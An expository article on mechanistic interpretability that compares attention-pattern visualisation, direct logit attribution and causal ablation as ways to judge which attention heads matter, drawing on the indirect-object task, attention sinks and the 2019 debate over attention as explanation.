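# Ranking kinds of evidence in mechanistic interpretability: attention patterns, output attribution and causal ablation

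## What an attention head does and three ways to measure it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its output, based on the numbers inside it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current large language models, and a good share of that concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one.

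A researcher who suspects that a particular attention head matters for some behaviour can check in three ways. The easiest is to look at which earlier words the head draws on. The researcher can also compute how far the head's output pushes the prediction towards the right answer, or remove the head and measure how much worse the model does. These measurements often rank the same heads differently, and researchers have argued for years about which ranking to trust.

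### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage and colleagues examined). It outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, which also encodes the token's position in the text. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which most papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP processes each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

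No component overwrites the vector that it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back in, so that each position carries a running sum, the residual stream. At the end of the last layer, the stream at the final position is

$$r = e + \sum_{h} o_h + \sum_{l} m_l$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the last token, $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ at that position and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers can only affect one another through it.

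To turn $r$ into a prediction, the model holds one more vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary (together these form the unembedding matrix) and takes the dot product of $u_t$ with $r$. The result is the token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then exponentiates all the logits and divides by their total, which gives the probabilities. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write each logit as a list of contributions, one per component:

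$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot e + \sum_{h} u_t \cdot o_h + \sum_{l} u_t \cdot m_l$$

Just before this step, real models rescale $r$ by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if we treat that number as a constant.

A single logit gives little information, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so researchers usually compare two. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a task that is now used in much of this literature, in which a model completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer of interest is "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". As *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, this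 is also the difference between the two log probabilities, because the softmax total is the same for both tokens and cancels. The logit difference therefore converts directly into the odds of "Mary" against "John".

Wang and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Across 100,000 such sentences, its logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49% because many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names. It is also the dot product of $r$ with the vector $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$, so it splits into contributions as a logit does.

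### Inside one head

Researchers say that heads "read", "write" and "attend". All three words are shorthand for matrix multiplication, and a head consists of the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$.

Two of them settle where the head reads. Suppose the current position is $i$, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream there when the head's layer begins. The head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the stream $x_j$ at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of the query with a key is a score for that pair of positions, and a softmax over the scores yields the attention weights:

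$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The weights are positive and sum to 1 over the positions $j$. This row of weights is the head's attention pattern at position $i$. Because the weights sum to 1, the head attends to something at every token, even in texts where there is no useful information for it to retrieve.

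The other two matrices settle what the head writes. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value, averages the values with the attention weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$ to get a vector of the right size for the stream:

$$\text{head output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Engineers usually implement the attention heads in a layer by concatenating their results and multiplying once by a large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the outputs, so it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution.

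In the formula, $A_{ij}$ depends only on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, while what a given position supplies depends only on $W_V$ and $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues conclude that where a head moves information from is completely separable from what it moves and how it writes it. They call the two halves the QK circuit and the OV circuit. This separation explains an oddity in their one-layer models. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" (for "keep in mind") and of "bay" (for "keep at bay"). But its effect on the output depends only on the source word, "keep", and on how strongly the head attends to it, so a head that raises the probability of both correct phrases must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

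The attention pattern therefore shows only part of what a head does. Two heads with identical patterns can write different vectors, with one promoting the word at the source and the other suppressing it. Also, $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, which by the middle layers holds much more than the token at that position because earlier heads have added to it.

Heads also affect each other through the running sum. A later head computes its queries, keys and values from that sum, which includes whatever earlier heads wrote. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head reads (through the query or the key) or what the later head passes on (through the value). It can do this without directly changing the logit difference, because the stream has many more dimensions than the one direction that separates "Mary" from "John". A vector at right angles to that direction adds nothing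 to the logit difference, but later heads can still read it.

### Three measurements and two kinds of effect

The first method is to read the weights $A_{ij}$, which show how much weight the head puts on each token from a given position in a given prompt.

The second, direct logit attribution, uses the additive form of the logit. It is the dot product of the head's output at the last position with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$. This gives the part of the logit difference that the head contributes directly, rather than through later components.

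The third is ablation. The researcher replaces the head's output with an uninformative value, such as zeros or its average over many texts, then runs the rest of the model and records how far the logit difference falls.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) distinguish between looking at attention patterns, which ordinarily gives a factual explanation of what the model attended to, and ablation, which gives a counterfactual explanation of what would have happened without the head. Direct logit attribution falls between the two. It requires no intervention on the model, but we can use its result to answer a counterfactual question, though a narrower one than ablation addresses. A distinction from the theory of causation helps identify that question.

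Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the whole change in recovery when patients get it and take aspirin as they normally would. The direct effect is the change in recovery when aspirin intake stays fixed. Which effect matters depends on the question. A health service that wants to know whether the drug benefits the population, given how people actually use aspirin, should look at the total effect. A manufacturer that plans to remove the headache and wants to know whether the drug will still work needs a direct effect.

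McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, carry these definitions over to language models. Let $Y$ be the output of interest on a given prompt, here the logit difference. Let $Z$ be the output of the component under study, and let $M$ stand for all the other components. On the ordinary run they take the values $z$ and $m$. The researcher changes $Z$ to some other value $z'$. Then

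$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z = z') - Y(Z = z)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(Z = z',\ M = m) - Y(Z = z)$$

In the first line, the later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream. In the second, the researcher holds them at their values from the ordinary run, so the change can affect the output only directly, through the final sum. Pearl worried that researchers could rarely measure this kind of direct effect in people, because they would need to observe the same patients both with and without the treatment. This is easier with neural networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt many times and read every intermediate value.

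McGrath and colleagues then show that ablation estimates the total effect and that direct logit attribution estimates the direct effect, apart from the sign. The second result holds as long as the rescaling before the final step stays fixed and the replacement value does not favour either answer. An attention weight estimates neither effect, because its definition does not refer to the output.

Only components at the last position can directly affect the prediction of the next token. A head at an earlier position can influence that prediction only if a later head moves its information to the last position, so its direct logit attribution is always zero, even when the head is essential.

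*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the same kind of intervention but calls the resulting change in output an indirect effect, because it treats the prompt as the cause and the component as a stage through which the prompt's influence passes. The definitions above treat the head itself as the cause, so the same quantity is the head's total effect.

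### Four invented heads

An invented example shows how much the measurements can disagree. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and the model has four heads that matter, A to D, all acting at the last token, "to". The model has no MLPs. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) states that the stream in such a model is exactly the sum of the embeddings and the heads' outputs. The example also leaves out the rescaling and assumes that the embedding favours neither name. Ablating a head means replacing its output with zeros. "Writes +3" means that a head raises the logit of Mary minus the logit of John by 3.

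Head A puts 0.95 of its attention on the start token, a marker that stands before every text, and writes 0.

Head D, in an early layer, puts 0.6 of its attention on the second "John". Its output also contributes 0 to the difference between the two names' scores, but it carries a signal that "John" has already occurred twice. Heads B and C use that signal in their queries. Without it, they promote both names equally, so each contributes 0 to the difference.

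Head B, in a middle layer, puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and writes +3.

Head C comes after B. It puts 0.5 of its attention on "Mary" and writes +0.5. If B's output is missing, C writes +2.5 instead.

With everything in place the logit difference is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John".

| Head | Largest attention weight | Direct contribution | Drop after ablation of this head alone |
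|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, start token (1st) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 0 (4th) |
| B | 0.80, "Mary" (2nd) | 3.0 (1st) | 1.0 (2nd) |
| C | 0.50, "Mary" (4th) | 0.5 (2nd) | 0.5 (3rd) |
| D | 0.60, second "John" (3rd) | 0 (joint 3rd) | 3.5 (1st) |

A different item ranks first in each column. By attention, the order is A, B, D, C. By direct contribution, it is B, then C, with A and D tied at zero. By ablation, it is D, B, C, A.

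Head A is the simplest case. It has the most concentrated attention of the four heads, but no bearing on the answer by either of the other measures. The weight of 0.95 accurately describes where the head reads, but nothing the head writes from there matters for this choice.

Direct attribution misses head D. All of D's influence passes through B and C, so its direct effect is zero even though its total effect is the largest possible. A researcher who ranked the heads by direct contribution and removed the bottom two would remove D along with A, and the model would lose the behaviour.

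B is harder to judge. It supplies 3.0 of the 3.5 logit difference, yet removing it lowers the difference by only 1.0. If C is held at its ordinary +0.5, removing B lowers the logit difference by 3.0, which is the direct effect. If C can change, it rises from +0.5 to +2.5 and offsets 2.0 of that loss, so the total effect is 1.0. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports similar compensation, though noisier and less complete, across several families of real models. B, C and D have rough counterparts in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, backup name mover heads and S-inhibition heads.

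If the researcher removes B and C together, nothing remains that writes in favour of "Mary", and the difference falls by the full 3.5, although the separate drops were 1.0 and 0.5. Kadem and Zheng describe this as a general pattern. When two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect, which suggests that it is unimportant, but removing both has a large effect. By contrast, removing B and D together lowers the difference by 3.5, less than the 4.5 total of their separate drops, because B has nothing left to contribute once D is gone.

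The direct contributions in the table add up to the clean total of 3.5, as they must. The ablation drops add up to 5.0, which has no particular meaning, so they cannot be read as shares of the behaviour. Ablating every combination of heads to get around this is impractical, because even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs among its 144 heads, and redundancy may involve more than two heads at once.

Every number in the table is accurate, but each column supports a different kind of claim. The 3.0 supports the claim that head B writes most of the answer on this prompt. It does not show that the model needs head B, because with B removed the difference is still 2.5, and "Mary" is still about twelve times as probable as "John". In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) acknowledge the same limit in an attribution method of their own, noting that a component can contribute much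 and still be causally unnecessary. Papers about attention heads often make claims of the form "head B is important", which could mean either that the head contributes much or that the model needs it.

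## Attention patterns: what they show and what they leave open

Attention patterns are easy to obtain. The model computes the weights every time it runs, and a researcher only has to save and plot them. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is the softmax $A_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})$, where the score $s_{ij}$ is the scaled dot product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$.

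The usual plot of an attention pattern is a heat map, a square grid with a row for each position $i$ and a column for each position $j$, where a darker cell means a larger weight. In a model that predicts the next token, the half above the diagonal is empty because no position can attend to later ones. Each grid covers one head on one prompt, so plotting every head in GPT-2 small for a single sentence takes 144 grids.

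Each cell in an attention pattern is a share of a fixed total. Suppose a head's scores are 4 for the start token, 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". The weights are then 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If we delete the start token and leave the other scores unchanged, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.73. A large weight can therefore mean that the head's query matches that position well or that it matches the other positions badly.

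Attention heat maps became popular because many of them seem to show grammatical relations. Kadem and Zheng recount early work on BERT, a transformer that fills in masked words, in which researchers found heads that link a verb to its object ("baked" to "cake") or a pronoun to the person it refers to ("her" to "lawyer"). The model uses the second head to work out who "her" is only if three further things are true, none of which the attention weights show: the head writes something sizeable from the position of "lawyer", what it writes concerns the lawyer, and some later component uses it.

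### Attention to the first token

In most language models, a large share of the attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. It was 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. The share stayed between 70% and 91% when they fed the models random tokens, so the sink depends little on the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report a figure of about 80% for Llama 3.1 405B, but they describe it in one place as the share of all attention that goes to the start token on a typical prompt and in another as the share of heads with a strong sink.

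All this attention moves very little information. Write $v_j$ for $W_O W_V x_j$, the vector that position $j$ supplies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to bound the length of the head's output:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j A_{ij} v_j \Big\rVert \le \sum_j A_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If most of a head's attention weight falls on a position whose value vector is close to zero, the head's output is small and the residual stream passes through almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues found this in LLaMA3-8B, where the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are short too, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token still gets a high attention score.

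The model has to distinguish the first token from later ones to treat it this way. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token receives a mixture of values, and *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the first attention layer already separates the two cases. A small set of MLP neurons then makes the first token's vector in the residual stream very long. This mechanism fails on a prompt that repeats one word over and over, because a mixture of identical values is the same as any one of them. Gu and colleagues found that on such prompts the share of heads with a sink dropped to zero in the Mistral and LLaMA models, but only to 62% in GPT2-XL, which adds a position signal to its embeddings.

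Attention sinks arise partly because softmax forces the attention weights to sum to 1. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid function instead, which removes this constraint, and no sinks appeared.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change in the first case and almost none in the second. Attending to the start token therefore lets the head stay mostly switched off on an ordinary sentence, which appears in a heat map as one dark column at the left edge.

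The model may still need the sink. Barbero and colleagues replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B and measured how far the change spread to the model's other internal vectors. It spread much further when they had removed the start token, because the attention weight that had gone there now went to real words. They argue that sinks protect deep models from mixing tokens until their representations become hard to tell apart. The sink may also not always be empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the model's output. If that holds up, a researcher can't dismiss a start-token column without checking the start token's value vector.

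### Weighting by the value vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) applies that check by plotting $\lVert A_{ij} v_j \rVert$, the length of the vector that position $j$ adds to the head's output, instead of $A_{ij}$. For example, a position with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.2 adds a vector of length 0.18, while a position with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 6 adds one of length 0.6, more than three times as long.

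"Attention is Not Only a Weight" analyzes BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that follows each paragraph, and that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. They guessed that attending to the separator was a way of doing nothing. The new measure supports that guess. By attention weight alone, the separators, the opening marker and punctuation dominate many layers, but their contribution is generally small once vector length is included. For the separator, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so the two factors tend to cancel for the separator.

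Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT discounts common words through the vectors rather than the weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 with the word's frequency rank), while the attention weights showed no such relation (0.06). A heat map of the weights would therefore not show this discounting.

In their other experiment, they could check the results against human annotations. They used attention in a German-to-English translation model to guess which German word each English word corresponds to. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with plain weights and 25.0% with the weighted measure. Two dedicated alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%, respectively.

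The correction takes little computation and is close to obligatory for a model with sinks, but it has limits. Vectors from two positions can point in opposite directions and cancel, so both positions look important even though the head writes almost nothing. A vector's length also doesn't show whether anything later in the model uses it. In a second version of the translation test, Kobayashi and colleagues matched German words to the English word the model was about to produce rather than the one it had just received as input. The layer with the longest vectors had an error rate of 83.0%, against 41.4% for the best layer, so its heads wrote a lot that had little to do with the alignment being tested.

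### What the position holds and what later components read

An attention heat map labels each column with a word, so it doesn't show what else earlier heads have added at that position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, give an example from the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". Early heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", which then carries a signal meaning roughly "this is the name of an aunt". Later heads attend to that position partly because of this signal, but the heat map labels the column only "Sally".

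A head can move information without affecting the model's choice of answer. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each matrix a head uses to read from it keeps only 64. Even a large vector can therefore lie entirely in directions that a given later head discards. If every later head and MLP discards the vector, and it is also orthogonal to the direction that separates the candidate answers, it has no effect on the choice. An attention pattern, weighted or not, can't rule this out because it depends only on computation up to the point where the head writes.

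### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention weights concerned an older kind of model, the recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and updates a hidden state as it goes. The bidirectional version (BiLSTM) does this once in each direction, so the whole text can influence each word's hidden state. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and a classifier turns the average into a label. Researchers highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the label.

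*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tests two expectations. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substantially different weights should change the prediction.

In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as the input for a word changes, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records the change in the output. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention's correlation with the gradient was 0.37, so the two put a random pair of words in the same order a little over two times in three. Its correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.30. On a task of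 sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, the correlation with the gradient was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the IMDB correlation rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network caused the low correlations, because it computes attention over states that mix many words, while the heat map shows each state as if it were one word.

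The second test kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for "adversarial" weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original on the classification tasks, and often found weights close to the maximum possible distance. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", but the model gave a score of 0.01 both times. The main exception was a set of hospital records that the model had to label for diabetes. For patients with the diagnosis, a few words provided most of the evidence, and moving attention off those words changed the output.

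Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the true measure of a word's importance, and they acknowledged that many irrelevant words could lower Kendall's τ. However, on all but one dataset, the gradient and leave-one-out measures agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the weaker agreement with attention.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a less demanding claim, that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever those states contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. In models that attend over the sentences of a document, they compared zeroing the highest weight with zeroing a random one. Zeroing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, but in 84% to 90% of documents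 neither changed the decision.

They then removed items one after another until the decision flipped. A good ranking of importance should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient beat ranking by attention weight, flipping the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. Without an encoder to mix the words, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This result, from a different kind of test, fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing.

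*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The original weights and the rest of the network had learned to work together, so swapping in arbitrary weights breaks the model being explained. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought Jain and Wallace asked too much of an explanation, since a second possible explanation of a prediction does not make the first one false.

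Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed learned attention by retraining each one with equal weights for every word and comparing F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy whose maximum is 1. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey newsgroup posts and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, so they dropped the last two datasets. Jain and Wallace had found their weakest correlations on the newsgroup posts, which is weaker evidence against attention if the model could classify those posts almost as well without learning it.

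Next they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. Attention was largely similar across copies on short film reviews (the SST dataset) but differed a good deal on the diabetes records without a diagnosis, so an adversary that shifts attention on those records has achieved less than it seems.

They also trained an adversary properly, as a whole model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. On IMDB, one such model scored 0.905, level with the original, despite very different attention. To test whether its attention weights were as good as the original's, they gave each set to a simple network that processes each word separately and must average the words using those weights. The table shows the simple network's F1 scores.

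| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On both sets of film reviews, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. They conceded that adversarial models exist, and that anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction should therefore be cautious.

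The table shows that the original weights are useful to another model, but not that the original model relied on the words they emphasize. The adversary predicts IMDB reviews just as well as the original while attending to words that are useless to a network that can't combine information across words. Presumably its recurrent layers first carry evidence from elsewhere in the review to those positions. If so, its heat map accurately shows which positions the attention layer draws on but is badly misleading about which words in the review determined the label.

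### What carries over to transformers

None of these three papers tested a transformer, and Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads might behave differently, so the papers' numbers shouldn't be applied to transformers. In the 2019 models, everything reached the classifier through one attention layer, so an attention weight could plausibly be read as the importance of a word. A transformer has many heads in parallel and a residual stream that bypasses all of them, so no single attention pattern can plausibly be read that way.

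The shuffling result is also doubtful for heads with a sink. If a head has 0.95 of its weight on a start token with a near-zero value, a random shuffle will usually move that weight to a real word and make the head's output much larger. Whether this changes the prediction depends on the head, but there is no reason to expect predictions to stay as stable as Jain and Wallace found.

The problem of mixing carries over to transformers and gets worse, because every layer mixes information across positions again. Different attention weights can also still produce the same output. For example, if two positions have the same value vector, the head can divide its attention between them in any proportion without changing what it writes.

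Later work found that whether attention weights are faithful explanations depends on the task. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a study that included self-attention, the kind used in transformers. In that study, attention weights agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement when the task involved two texts, such as a question and a passage, but they were not faithful explanations when there was only one. *Order in the Court* (2021) mentions that Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone worries about whether attention is faithful when researchers already have methods designed to measure the importance of inputs.

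That is a good answer for someone who wants to know which words led to a label. But a researcher studying what a particular head does still needs the attention pattern, because the attention weights are one of the two factors in the formula for the head's output.

Small attention weights are more conclusive than large ones. If a head gives "John" a weight of 0.001, it has taken almost nothing from that position on this prompt, unless the value vector there is extremely long. We can then rule out that route, though the information might still arrive through another head or another position. A large weight supports only the hypothesis that the head moves something from the attended position to the current one. The value vectors can make this hypothesis more or less plausible, but testing it requires changing the model.

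### Explaining why a head attends where it does

An attention pattern also needs explaining. If a head finds the right name and copies it, most of its task is finding the name, and a description that starts from "the head attends to Mary" doesn't explain how the head does this.

Attribution graphs, a method from Anthropic, had this gap. The researchers broke the model's internal vectors down into features, directions that tend to stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". In the graph for a prompt, the nodes are the active features and the edges show how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. To make the contributions add up, the researchers froze the attention patterns by running the prompt, recording every attention weight and treating the weights as constants. With these weights fixed, a head is a linear map, so its effects are simple to trace.

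The graphs treated attention patterns as constants, so they could not show what caused those patterns. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". Kamath and colleagues point out that this amounts to saying the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The graphs also added all the attention heads together, so a reader could not see which heads carried an edge.

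Their remedy starts from the scores before the softmax. Suppose the stream at the reading position is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $p_m$, and the stream at the position being read is a sum of features $f_n$ with strengths $q_n$. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score multiplies out into one term for each pair:

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = \sum_m \sum_n p_m q_n \, f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n + \text{bias and error terms}$$

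The error terms cover whatever the features fail to capture. Sorting the remaining terms by size shows which feature pairs pushed the score up or down most. In a variant of the prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", two pairs stood out. The feature for "Mary" on the reading side matched the feature for "the token after Mary" on the other side, and the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" matched itself across the two sides. The cross terms were weak, so the two matches contributed separately to the head's attention to "Sue".

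To find out which heads matter for an edge, Kamath and colleagues compute a loading for each one. For an edge from a feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $j$ to a feature with strength $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $i$, the loading is

$$a_s a_t \,(v_t^\top W_O W_V v_s)\, A_{ij}$$

The attention weight is one of several factors in a head's loading. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading near zero if its value and output matrices don't turn the source feature into the target feature.

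A yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow best shows what frozen attention patterns had hidden. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes, and it answers no if the question has "red" instead. In the graphs for both questions, the features that led to the answer received strong input from features at the word "banana", and no difference in those inputs explained the different answers. However, one group of attention heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it does not, and each group writes a different signal. The model compares the colour with the fruit in the attention scores, which the older graphs had held fixed.

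Kamath and colleagues tested this account by intervening. They weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only in these heads' query inputs. The first group of heads attended less to "banana", the second group attended more to it, and the answer changed from yes to no. For "Aunt Sally", they suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of the relevant heads, and the model began to guess common aunts' names. To get this effect, they had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate when the altered ones stop attending.

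The method explains individual scores, but a pattern also depends on how the scores compare with each other. Explaining why a head attends to one position may therefore require explaining why it attends less to the others, and Kamath and colleagues can only do that by inspecting the negative terms by hand. They also set aside the effect of word order, which presumably matters when a text mentions several aunts. The evidence in the banana case and the others is a handful of worked prompts in one model.

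Kadem and Zheng (2026) rank attention visualisation below intervention. They class it with methods that describe a trained model's behaviour from outside, and consider it a good source of hypotheses that researchers must then test by changing the model. This seems right for a bare heat map, where the darkest column is often a start token with no content. Attributing the scores to features provides more information because it recovers part of the computation that produced the pattern. Kamath and colleagues also tested their explanation by using the list of feature pairs to choose which features to change. They accepted it once the attention and the answer had both changed as it predicted.

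## Direct logit attribution: a head's direct contribution to the output

An attention pattern describes a head's computation only up to the point where the head writes to the residual stream. Direct logit attribution takes the vector the head writes and measures how much it raises one token's logit relative to another's.

### Deriving the terms

The final residual stream $r$ is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Before the model multiplies $r$ by the unembedding, it applies a normalisation step, usually LayerNorm or a close relative called RMSNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write LayerNorm as

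$$\text{LN}(r) = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $r$, the model learned the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean. Researchers can fold $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the neighbouring weights. They can't do this with the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on every component's output at once.

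After the folding, the logit of token $t$ is $b_t + (u_t \cdot r)/\sigma$, where $b_t$ is a constant that comes from $\beta$. The researcher runs the prompt, records $\sigma$ and then treats it as a constant too. As *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, this makes the last normalisation linear, so the components' contributions add up:

$$\text{logit}_t = b_t + \frac{u_t \cdot e}{\sigma} + \sum_h \frac{u_t \cdot o_h}{\sigma} + \sum_l \frac{u_t \cdot m_l}{\sigma}$$

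Researchers compare two tokens here too, because a head that raises the logit of "Mary" can raise the logit of "John" at least as much. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference is $(o_h \cdot \delta)/\sigma$, where $\delta = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$.

The result depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. A head that promotes every name equally scores zero if the wrong answer is "John" but would score well if it were "the". *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) avoids the choice by subtracting the average of all the unembedding vectors, so that each term compares the predicted token with the whole vocabulary.

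A head's term also splits by source token, because the head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from:

$$\frac{o_h \cdot \delta}{\sigma} = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}\,(v_j \cdot \delta)}{\sigma}$$

Here $v_j$ is again $W_O W_V x_j$, the vector that position $j$ supplies. A position with a large attention weight still gets a term near zero if $v_j$ is very short or at right angles to $\delta$. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over spans of the prompt to compare how much two sources of input contribute to the next token.

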